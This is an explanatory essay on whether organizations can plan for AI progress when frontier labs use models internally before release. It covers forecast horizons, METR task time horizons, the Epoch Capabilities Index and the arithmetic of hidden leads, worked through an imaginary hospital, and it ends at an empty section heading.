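# Whether organizations can plan for AI capabilities they cannot observe

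## What a planning horizon is and what outsiders can see of AI progress

A planning horizon is how far ahead an organization plans. Hospitals, ministries and manufacturers often plan five or ten years ahead because buildings take years to build and specialists take years to train. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) complicates these plans because outsiders cannot observe the newest models. A few companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, build the most capable models at any given time, called frontier models, and their staff use them before customers do.

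Many organizations have dealt with this by leaving AI progress out of their plans. Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, wrote in the newsletter One Useful Thing in 2024 that planning horizons often stretched a decade or more, yet very few organizations were seriously allowing for further improvement in AI. He based this on conversations, not a survey. People who do try to allow for it disagree about whether an outsider can, and the disagreement depends on four lengths of time that people tend to treat as one when they talk about "long-term planning".

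An imaginary hospital wants software to draft clinical notes. A vendor offers it for $10,000 a month on a five-year contract, or for $13,000 a month with no obligation beyond the current month. The hospital's planning horizon is ten years, the period its budget covers. Its commitment period is the time before it can change course at acceptable cost, which is five years under the first contract and one month under the second. If the hospital could cancel the five-year contract after six months for a small fee, its commitment period would be six months, despite the five-year term.

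Now suppose that a rival tool will eventually do the same work for $4,000 a month, and the hospital knows everything except when it will arrive. The five-year contract costs $600,000 regardless. Paying monthly and switching to the rival after *m* months costs 13,000*m* + 4,000(60 − *m*) = 240,000 + 9,000*m* dollars. The two options cost the same at *m* = 40, so the monthly contract is cheaper if the rival arrives sooner and the five-year contract is cheaper if it arrives later. Once the hospital knows the rival won't arrive within 40 months, learning the exact date would not change its choice. Forty months is therefore the hospital's forecast horizon, meaning how far ahead information about the future can still change the best decision today. It is shorter than the contract and much shorter than the budget.

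The remaining term, the predictability limit, is how far ahead forecasts are still accurate enough to improve a decision. An organization has a separate limit for each thing it forecasts. The hospital might forecast the software market fairly well for a year and be guessing after that, but it can estimate its number of elderly patients ten years out because those patients are already alive.

### How far ahead a planner needs to see

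The idea of a forecast horizon comes from the study of factories. *Production Planning Over Time* (Modigliani and Hohn, 1955) considers a firm that knows how much of a product it must deliver in each future period and wants to minimize the total cost of making and storing it. The paper shows that, under certain conditions, the best plan breaks into separate intervals. The firm can find the best schedule for each interval on its own, because requirements before or after it make essentially no difference. This happens most readily when storage is expensive relative to production.

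Lee and Orr (1977), in *Further Results on Planning Horizons in the Production Smoothing Problem*, traced the result to a bottleneck: stock cannot fall below zero. A toy maker that builds up stock for December and sells the last of it by January carries nothing forward. As long as storage costs enough that it would never start on next summer's toys in October, next summer's orders have no bearing on October's output. *Planning Horizons for Production Smoothing with Deterministic Demands* accordingly puts the horizon for many seasonal firms within a few periods after the peak, provided demand then drops far enough. (Lee and Orr write "planning horizon" for what later authors call a forecast horizon, a usage that still causes confusion.)

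Factories seldom know future demand exactly. *Concepts of Forecast and Decision Horizons* (Bès and Sethi, 1988) formalized the idea of a forecast horizon for problems with uncertainty, and *Forecast Horizons for Production Planning with Stochastic Demand* (Garcia and Smith, 1997) gave a definition that planners can use. Period *T* is a forecast horizon if today's best decision is the same under any two forecasts that agree up to *T*, however they differ afterwards. The 1997 paper's proof also suggests how to find one. The planner solves the problem twice, once assuming zero demand in every period after *T* and once assuming the greatest possible demand in every period after *T*. If both solutions call for the same production today, no demand between those extremes can change it, and the planner may stop forecasting. If they differ, the planner extends the forecast by one period and repeats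 the test.

A hospital could borrow the procedure by asking what it would do today if AI stopped improving after next year, and what it would do today if AI could do all its office work after next year. But Garcia and Smith's method depends on today's best output moving in one direction as future demand rises, and decisions about AI may not follow that pattern. Moderate progress might be a reason to train more staff to supervise software, and extreme progress a reason to train fewer. The best decision could then be the same at both extremes but different for moderate progress.

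The choice between keeping a machine and replacing it while better ones keep appearing is closer to the hospital's problem. Sethi and Chand (1979), in *Planning Horizon Procedures for Machine Replacement Models*, proved that for several models of this kind, a finite forecast of technology is enough to determine the first replacement decision, however long the firm expects to operate. Hopp and Nair (1991), in *Timing replacement decisions under discontinuous technological change*, let the arrival dates of future technologies be uncertain, as in the hospital's case, and found a procedure that for some situations uses the least forecast data possible. In a numerical study of when to order stock, Federgruen and Tzur found that planning horizons were usually short, spanning only a few orders.

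These results are encouraging, but they depend on strong assumptions. Hopp and Nair's firm knows what each future technology will cost and is uncertain only about when it will arrive. A buyer of AI may not know what the next model will be able to do or what it will cost to run. *A Theory of Rolling Horizon Decision Making* (Sethi and Sorger, 1991) describes the general difficulty. Forecasts of more distant periods are more expensive or less reliable, and beyond some point no forecast is available at any price and the planner cannot even assign probabilities. Businesses commonly respond with a rolling plan. A firm forecasts some periods ahead, fixes only the decision it must make now, and repeats the process next period.

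A rolling plan works only if the decision made now does not restrict later ones. A plan is at risk when its forecast horizon exceeds the predictability limit and the organization cannot shorten the commitment. The hospital's choice depends on events up to 40 months away, and it can predict perhaps twelve months ahead, so it has no good grounds for signing the five-year contract. But it can take monthly terms, under which it only has to check each month whether the rival has arrived. Monthly terms cost an extra $180,000 over five years if the rival never arrives, while signing for five years wastes $252,000 if the rival arrives after one year. If the hospital were deciding how large a records department to build, and could not rent the space, it would have to commit on a guess.

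### From training to release

How much outsiders can see of a model depends partly on what stage it has reached between training and sale. The developer first trains the model on a very large body of text and other data, then adjusts its behavior with further training. Next comes internal deployment, when the company uses the model for its own work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines the term as making a system available exclusively to the developing organization. The developer may then give limited access to testers or chosen partners, and finally put the model on general release. The time from first internal use to general release, called the release lag, has no fixed length. Stix and colleagues expect a growing number of models to stay inside their developers, possibly for as long as they are in service.

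Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, its published account of the model's abilities and safety tests, shows the stages in one case. Early signs in training suggested the model would be very capable, and Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use it widely. Staff began using an early version on February 24, 2026. Outside groups, including government organizations, tested the model for dangerous abilities. Anthropic published the card on April 7, six weeks after internal use began, and announced that it would offer the model only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. A hospital could then read the test scores but could not try the model on its own notes.

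| Stage | What outsiders can see | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Chip sales, data-center construction, occasional leaks | Whether the training is going well, and how intermediate versions score |
| Internal deployment | Executives' remarks, leaks, whatever the developer chooses to report | Which model the staff use, for what work, and how much time it saves them |
| Limited access | A system card, if the developer publishes one, and accounts from partners and testers | How the model does on their own tasks |
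| General release | Prices, scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), independent tests, their own trials | Training methods, and any stronger model already in use inside |

Some of these signs are more useful than others. Chip sales show how much computing power developers are buying, which is better evidence of effort than of results. A model's price reflects competition as well as running costs. Leaks can be early, but outsiders can do little to check them. Trying a model on one's own work gives the best evidence, but that evidence arrives last.

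Some outsiders see more than the public does. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers therefore see METR's judgment without most of the evidence behind it. Inside access has limits too, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers shared METR's uncertainty about it.

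### Task time horizon and doubling time

Outsiders who want to follow AI progress need a measure that stays meaningful as models improve. Most benchmarks stop being useful once a model answers nearly everything correctly, because scores can no longer rise much. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), at METR, proposed measuring models by the length of the tasks they can do. A model's task time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays experts to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then has the model attempt each task six times, fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

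A two-hour task time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't mean that the model can do half of everything that takes a person two hours. GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check, and the human times are those of a capable newcomer, not of someone who already knows the project. A hospital therefore can't use the horizon to work out what share of its office work a model could take over.

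The doubling time is how long a measure of capability takes to double. If a model's task time horizon is *H* today and the doubling time is *d*, the horizon after time *t* is *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*). Small differences in *d* produce large differences in the horizon over a planning period. A one-hour horizon grows to 16 hours after two years if the doubling time is six months, and to 64 hours if it is four months.

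Errors in the starting level have a limited effect on forecasts. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way, or about 1.2 doublings. An error of that size throughout would move the date at which models reach a given task length by about 1.2 doubling times, but would not change the slope of the trend. If METR had stronger experts attempt the harder tasks, the slope could be wrong too, but the reanalysis did not test for this bias.

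The measure covers the models METR has been able to test, which are mainly public. METR skips some releases and publishes results for others late. In May 2026 it warned that its tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were becoming harder to measure even as they rose.

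### Fast progress and hidden progress

Buyers of computer chips planned around very fast improvement for decades, so speed alone does not explain why planning for AI is difficult. Chip density doubled about every two years from the 1960s, a pattern known as Moore's law. Mollick, who studied it, wrote in One Useful Thing that the doubling became a shared target for the whole industry, with many firms working on the next generation by different routes. Outsiders saw a steady trend and missed the failed attempts. From the 1990s, chip makers also jointly published their expectations in a technology roadmap, which set out some fifteen years ahead what each generation of chips would require, so a computer maker could design a product for chips that did not yet exist.

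A planner who knows the rate of progress can work out the best policy even when progress is very fast. *A Paradox in Equipment Replacement under Technological Improvement* (Cheevaprawatdomrong and Smith, 2001) models a firm whose costs of buying, running and maintaining equipment all fall by a constant factor λ each period, where λ is less than 1. If the firm discounts next period's costs by a factor γ, the improvement replaces γ with the smaller number γλ. The paper proves that faster improvement never shortens the best interval between replacements and may lengthen it, because later upkeep becomes cheap relative to the purchase price. This result depends on the assumption that old machines also get cheaper to maintain, which will often be false. Still, the firm in the model can calculate its best policy however fast costs fall, because it knows λ.

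AI developers publish no comparable roadmap. Outsiders can see a trend drawn mostly from released models, but they don't know how much progress has been made beyond its last point. The faster AI improves, the more this unseen progress matters. If the best internal model is a release lag *L* ahead of the best public one and both improve at the same rate, the internal model is more capable by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*), where *d* is the time capability takes to double. With a three-month lag, its advantage is 9 percent if capability doubles every two years and 68 percent if it doubles every four months.

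Some argue that outsiders cannot plan far ahead because AI progress is fast and they cannot see its leading edge, so the predictability limit is short while many commitments remain long. One reply is that outsiders can extrapolate from public trends, because released models have improved regularly enough. Another is that they can plan by the pace of adoption, since organizations take up new tools slowly and outsiders can watch them do it. Planners who distrust forecasts altogether look for a robust plan, one that does acceptably well across many futures though it may be best in none. Others would commit for shorter periods, or commit later, and accept the extra cost, as the hospital does with its monthly contract. Still others would require the laboratories to disclose more about the models they use internally, so that outsiders can plan from better information.

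## The case that planning from outside the labs fails

The argument that outsiders cannot plan for AI has four premises, and no single author states them all. They come from writers with other concerns, mainly that a company might lose control of a powerful model or use one to gain too much power.

1. AI companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them. Stix and colleagues expect this of the most advanced future systems.
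2. Those models speed up the research that produces the next ones. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, built a detailed fictional scenario around this feedback.
3. Outsiders learn what models can do mainly from releases. Anyone can notice progress in a model on public sale, as Stix and colleagues point out, but not in one that stays inside the company.
4. Outsiders therefore miss a change of pace when it begins, and they may know least when it matters most. Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, written for the AI safety organization Redwood Research, suggest that companies may be most secretive at exactly that time.

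If all four hold, an organization outside the labs is planning from a trend that may already have ended. Stix and colleagues come closest to this conclusion. They write that for a decade the public could see AI progress and extrapolate from it well enough to prepare, but that automated research would make this increasingly difficult. Their argument is about governments and society at large, but it also applies to a hospital, which extrapolates from the same public record.

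### Why companies might hold models back

Companies naturally use their models first, since they must finish a model before they can sell it. The argument depends on how long they wait to release them, and on whether they will have reasons to wait longer. Stix and colleagues offer two such reasons. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a model that can do their work may be worth more inside the company than on sale. And a company that expects the winner to take most of the market has little reason to let competitors use its best model, or even learn that it exists.

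Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, heard similar reasons when they interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer on what companies would do with a model that could meaningfully speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep it internal and a fifth expected a public release. The reasons for keeping models internal included competitive advantage, which came up in 12 interviews, and scarce computing power, which came up in 10, since chips answering customers' questions cannot run experiments.

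In ten interviews, researchers also raised the main objection, that AI companies need revenue and investors. One startup founder thought people overrated the chance of secrecy, since laboratories have to raise another $20 billion every year and holding a model back is expensive. The interviewers invited 182 researchers and spoke to 25, many of whom they found through referrals or the researchers' own writing on the subject, so the proportions are weak evidence about researchers in general, and the reasons are more informative. A company will probably release models quickly if it depends on customers for its next round of funding, but it might not if it can pay for its research some other way.

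Companies can also release some models while withholding their best ones. One interviewee, a doctoral student, predicted that developers would keep their largest models to themselves and sell cheaper ones made by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. Customers would then see regular releases, none as capable as the best internal model.

Outsiders can miss an acceleration in AI research even if they have access to the model causing it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects defining internal deployment as exclusive use by the developer, because companies also give publicly available models privileged jobs such as AI research. A hospital might draft its notes with the same model that is speeding up a laboratory's research and have no way of knowing. For models that only the developer can use, the paper uses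 the term "unreleased models", and it notes that the most capable of these may be especially hard to assess.

### How research could speed up out of sight

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback into steps. More capable models supply more research labor, the extra labor raises total research effort, and that effort produces more capable models. Progress keeps accelerating only if the whole loop is strong enough, and the step from labor to total effort is the easiest to doubt. Experiments need computing power, so added researchers, human or artificial, may have to wait for chips. Davidson thinks this bottleneck has not yet taken hold, because AI has already roughly doubled the speed of research, but that it could later.

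Stix and colleagues give an example in which ordinary research makes AI algorithms three times as efficient each year, so that after a year a developer can match an earlier result with a third of the computing power. If an internal model raises the improvement to nine times a year, the developer makes a year's ordinary progress in six months, because 9 is 3 squared. Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate of progress, but measured in time it is a doubling. Better algorithms do not require new data centers, which outsiders have so far used as a sign of progress. Stix and colleagues conclude that a rapid, software-driven acceleration might give no visible warning.

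*AI 2027* follows such an acceleration month by month at a fictional company called OpenBrain. It measures research speed with a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI's help as it would in a week and a half without it.

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's best model | Research multiplier | Best OpenBrain model on public sale |
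|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Agent-1 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Agent-1 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Agent-1 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | Agent-1 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 | Agent-3-mini |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Agent-3-mini |

OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 because the model is dangerous and because it would rather use it for research. It has promised to show models to Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it interprets this as external deployment only, so the institute sees nothing. In July 2027 it releases Agent-3-mini, which is weaker than Agent-3 and sells for a tenth of the price. Even so, the model astonishes the public. People first hear of Agent-4 in October, when a whistleblower leaks a memo about it to a newspaper. When algorithmic progress is 50 times faster than normal, a month of secrecy hides about four years of ordinary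 progress, at least until diminishing returns set in.

A scenario can show that a sequence of events is coherent, but it is not evidence that the events will happen. *AI 2027* expresses more confidence about 2025 and 2026, where it mostly extrapolates trends in straight lines, than about anything later. It says progress in 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than it describes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (November 2026) judged that real research was speeding up several months ahead of the scenario's schedule.

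A hospital has no direct use for a model it cannot buy, but it will eventually buy that model's successors. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) argue that a lab's internal use of a model affects what its successors are like and when they arrive.

### How large the hidden lead is

With a release lag of *L* months and a capability doubling time of *d* months, a company's best internal model is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as its best public one. This factor, the hidden lead, stays the same as long as *L* and *d* do, because the best public model is always the best model the company had *L* months earlier.

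Suppose, for illustration, that the release lag is 15 weeks, or 3.45 months, and the best public model can do 20-hour tasks. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the recent pace that Kinniment and colleagues found for public models, the hidden lead is 2^(3.45/3.6), or about 1.9, so the best internal model could do tasks of about 39 hours. With a doubling time of seven months, which *METR Time Horizons* gives as METR's older estimate, the lead is about 1.4, and the best internal model could do tasks of about 28 hours.

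The result depends heavily on the lag. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* guessed in 2025 that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after it existed. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that range gives a hidden lead of a factor of 1.8 to 5.7. The formula also assumes the company eventually sells the same model it uses internally. If it sells a distilled version, the lead is larger.

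An outsider who knows roughly what *L* and *d* are can plan around a steady lead by multiplying the public figure by the hidden lead, or by shifting the trend line forward by *L* months. Planning is harder when the pace changes. Suppose the internal doubling time halves one day from 3.6 months to 1.8, a speed-up about as large as the one in Stix and colleagues' example. For the next 3.45 months the company releases only models it had before the change, so every release falls on the old trend.

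| Months since the change | Internal capability on the old trend | Actual internal capability | Old trend too low by a factor of | New releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | On the old trend |
| 3.45 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 1.9 | On the old trend |
| 6.45 | 3.5 | 12 | 3.5 | 1.8 times the old trend |
| 9.45 | 6.2 | 38 | 6.2 | 3.2 times the old trend |

The table sets capability at 1 on the day of the change. When the first sign appears, after 3.45 months, an outsider's projection of internal capability is already too low by a factor of 1.9. If outsiders need six more months of releases to be sure, the projection is too low by a factor of about 6 by then.

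Six months is an assumption, but there are good reasons to think confirming a change takes time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration on three measures but not on a fourth. For the fourth, it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, so it had little chance of detecting a change. But a planner who took the first few surprising releases seriously, without waiting for certainty, would keep the error well below 6.

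Companies also release models at intervals, which makes a change look more sudden from outside than it is. In a reply to a reader of *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, its author expected AI's usefulness to grow fairly smoothly inside the companies and in jumps outside them. If a company releases a model every 3.6 months, the old pace of progress makes each one twice as capable as the last, and the new pace makes it four times as capable.

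Errors in estimating capability matter to the hospital because they lead it to misjudge when the cheap rival tool will arrive. Suppose the tool depends only on model capability and would reach the market in about 22 months on the old trend. If the internal doubling time halves today, the tool arrives in about 13 months. A hospital that waits nine and a half months to be sure of the change then has about three and a half months to prepare.

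### Why more public data may not help

Running more benchmarks on more models more often would give a better estimate of the old trend, but the public record can be consistent with more than one internal history. In one history, a company's best internal model has doubled in capability every 3.6 months up to today. In another, it did so until 3.45 months ago and has doubled every 1.8 months since. If the company releases its models with a lag of 3.45 months, it has released exactly the same models in both histories. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from those models which history is true, even though internal capability today is 1.9 times as high in the second.

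If the lag stays the same, outsiders can tell the two histories apart by waiting, because the releases will differ from now on. A growing lag can hide the difference for as long as it keeps growing. Suppose the internal doubling time halves and, from the day the first faster model is due for release, the company lengthens its lag by half a month every month. Its internal capabilities grow twice as fast as before, but each month it releases only half a month's worth of that progress, so the public trend still doubles every 3.6 months. After a year of this, the lag has grown from 3.45 months to 9.45, and the best internal model is 38 times as capable as the best public one. Had nothing changed, it would have been 1.9 times as capable, and the public would have seen the same models on the same dates.

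A company could produce this pattern without meaning to deceive anyone, for example by selling distilled models that improve at a steady rate while it keeps the originals. But the pattern would be hard to sustain for long by accident, because the pace of releases would have to keep matching the old trend. Outsiders could detect a growing lag between first use and release if they knew when the company first used each model, but not from more test scores for released models. Developers sometimes publish the date of first use, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview.

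### Shorter horizons or useless plans

The premises can support the weak conclusion that outsiders can't predict as far ahead as before, or the strong conclusion that planning from outside the labs becomes useless.

The same arithmetic roughly quantifies the weak conclusion. Suppose a planner can tolerate a forecast of public models that is wrong by a factor of four, and fears that the doubling time may halve from 3.6 months to 1.8 without notice. In the worst case, the change happened just after the company first used its latest public model. The planner's forecast for *h* months ahead would then be too low by a factor of 2^(*h*/3.6), which reaches four at 7.2 months. An employee of the company can already see the models it will release over the next 3.45 months, so with the same tolerance the employee can forecast 10.65 months ahead, which is further than the outsider by exactly the release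 lag. If the doubling time were seven months and might fall to 3.5, the limits would be 14 months for the outsider and 17.45 for the employee.

Buck, who drafted the essay for Buck and Anders, made a similar estimate, guessing that access to a company's private information would be about as useful for AI safety work as seeing 2.5 months into the future. This is one person's estimate. Buck also talks to AI company staff all the time, so someone without those contacts, such as a hospital administrator, is probably further behind.

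Much of the uncertainty exists inside the labs too. A research scientist at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that rapid self-improvement was like an event horizon, beyond which they could not see. The AI Futures Project reported in 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid 2028 in about three months. If forecasters who follow the subject closely revise their dates by more than a year in that time, removing outsiders' lag of a few months would leave most of the uncertainty in place.

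The weak conclusion therefore seems right, and it is modest for an organization that plans five years ahead. The strong conclusion holds only if three more things are true.

One assumption behind this case is that the lag keeps growing or progress keeps accelerating. If the doubling time falls once, to 1.8 months, and the lag stays at 3.45 months, the hidden lead rises from a factor of 1.9 to 3.8 and then stays there. Outsiders are wrong for a while, then learn the new pace and can correct for it. They fall permanently behind only if the pace changes again before they have caught up, or if releases stop reflecting the pace.

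AI Futures Project predicted that company leaders would keep human-level AI secret for longer than they had kept earlier models, for fear of a public backlash, a government shutdown or a faster race with competitors. It conceded in the same essay that secrecy might be impossible if training such a system required millions of interactions with customers. Buck and Anders expected competition to shorten release delays in the near term, but thought this might reverse if one company used AI research to pull clearly ahead. Safety concerns can also delay releases. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

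The strong conclusion also requires that outsiders have no other evidence. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* lists several signs that would be hard to suppress, including huge data centers, repeated fundraising, talkative employees and foreign spies. It also gives reasons why each might fail to expose a company. The company could build its data centers before the acceleration began, and a building full of chips looks the same whether they serve customers or do research. It could raise money by selling weaker models. If AI did most of the work, few people would need to know, and a company can monitor AI workers far more closely than human ones. The essay still rates a secret acceleration as somewhat unlikely, and suggests that an outsider might notice a company running far more computing power than its public models could use. In *AI 2027*, secrecy fails once a single employee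 decides to talk.

Organizations can use these signs without knowing what the hidden models can do. If a hospital learns from a leak or an odd pattern of spending that the pace of AI progress has probably changed, it can stop signing long contracts until it knows more. Outside planning would be useless only if outsiders lacked even that much warning.

Finally, the organization must be unable to shorten its commitments. A forecasting error is harmless if it leaves the best decision unchanged. With the hospital's forecast horizon of 40 months, the monthly contract is the right choice whether the rival tool comes in 22 months, as expected, or in 13. If the hospital signs for five years expecting the tool in 60 months, but faster progress brings it in about 32, the hospital pays about $72,000 more than it would have on monthly terms. It could have avoided this loss by paying for the flexible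 contract.

It has no such option with the records department, which it must choose a size for, build, and then keep for decades. If the right size depends on what AI can do in ten years, better information about this year's internal models would help very little. The strong conclusion is most plausible for decisions like this one, where an AI company's own employees would not know what to build either.

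## The case for planning on public trends, and how such forecasts have done

Most organizations only need to know what they will be able to buy. A hospital cannot draft notes with an unreleased model, so only progress in released models matters to its budget, and outsiders can measure that progress. If the measurements follow a regular curve, the hospital can extend it and plan from it, as computer makers once planned from Moore's law, without learning any company's secrets.

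The public trend in AI capabilities can keep its shape even when companies withhold their newest models. A steady delay between building and releasing models only shifts the trend later, and competition tends to keep that delay short, because a company that withholds a better model loses customers to a rival selling one nearly as good. When one company does hold a model back, its rivals' releases continue the trend, so a single company's caution delays it only a little.

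The public curve also already reflects much hidden activity. Developers had failed training runs, secret projects and postponed launches throughout the years that METR has charted, yet released models improved fairly steadily. A planner who extends the curve assumes that whatever made it regular will continue, but does not need to know what that was.

### How METR and Epoch AI build their curves

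The curve that METR fits to find a model's task time horizon is a logistic one, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. If a task takes people time *t* (usually the geometric mean of their successful attempts), the curve can be written as

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^β),

where *p* is the model's chance of success, *H* is its task time horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *H* the chance is one half. The length at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time is *H* × 4^(−1/β), or a quarter of *H* if β is 1. A hospital that wants to leave software unsupervised should look at the 80 percent figure, or something stricter still. METR finds that the 50 and 80 percent horizons follow very similar trends, but does not publish a 99 percent horizon, which would require many more tasks, most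 of them very short.

METR's estimates depend on which tasks it includes. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, although neither model had changed. Higher estimates for recent models and lower ones for older models made the trend since 2023 steeper, cutting the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131.

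The choice of starting date matters more. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for that year, against 185 for 2024, and concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. By early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* described horizons as growing about tenfold a year, or doubling about every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) took up a sizable share of spending on computing. Kinniment and colleagues reported the same doubling time in November 2026, so the slowdown had not arrived by then.

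| Source | Period | Doubling time | Implied growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196 days | 13-fold |
| ryan_greenblatt, August 2025 | 2025 to date | 135 days | 42-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 300-fold |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Recent public models | 3.6 months | 100-fold |

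Three of these rows come from a single METR data release, but they show growth of 13-fold, 48-fold or 300-fold depending on where the trend line begins. Planners who want to follow the trend therefore also need to decide how much history to use.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many benchmarks because each one is useful for only a short time. Epoch AI, a research group, gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The model's predicted score on the benchmark is 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))). Epoch AI chooses the values that best reproduce all the scores it has collected. Two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared if other models share benchmarks with both. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

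Epoch AI scored the first GPT-4 (March 2023) at 126, GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150 and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) at 158. Scores rose by about 0.8 points a month between the first two models and 1.0 between the last two. Lee later reported scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty, since the uncertainty interval for GPT-5.5 ran from 155 to 166. The ranking also varies by subject. Fable 5.1 led Astra by 167 to 164 on software engineering benchmarks.

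### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

The benchmark shortage that Kinniment and colleagues warn of arises because long tasks are expensive to build and to time. In January 2026, METR had human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. Kinniment and colleagues' report, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the best models would go from a 32-hour horizon to a 64-hour one in less time than most organizations would need to hire the specialists.

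METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones for its November report. It found that public models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, but did worse on tasks that required judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

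Epoch AI had raised the same concern about its evidence of faster progress, which came mostly from programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, which makes it easy for developers to use reinforcement learning there. Progress may not have sped up elsewhere. Software can check some parts of a hospital's notes, such as the spelling of drug names, but it takes a clinician to see that a note has left out the reason for the visit.

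The scale itself may be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For tasks that take people about two to 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly rose with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's estimates for GPT-4 start at about three and a half minutes, so a trend line beginning in 2023 includes this easy stretch, which current models are well past. That stretch probably accounts for some of the speed the line shows.

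*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* makes the more radical objection that benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another but not how much better. If so, "how fast is AI improving?" has no good answer. A planner can avoid part of this problem by asking for a date instead of a quantity. The hospital could write a test from its own notes, set a passing mark, and record when a public model first passes, which requires only a ranking. But predicting that date still requires some scale to extrapolate along, and the objection applies to that scale too.

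Work inside the laboratories gives another reason for caution. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the task lengths implied by benchmark trends with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. For the same models at 80 percent success, the trends gave lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam considers the reply that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, but the gap is still too large to ignore. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work. None of them, including the two that led the ECI, did the tasks as well as Epoch AI would expect of an employee.

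If real work always trailed the benchmarks by a factor of 33, planners could correct for it by adding a year and a half to every date, since 33 is about five doublings at 3.6 months each. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, in which case a fixed correction would not work.

### How quickly forecast errors grow

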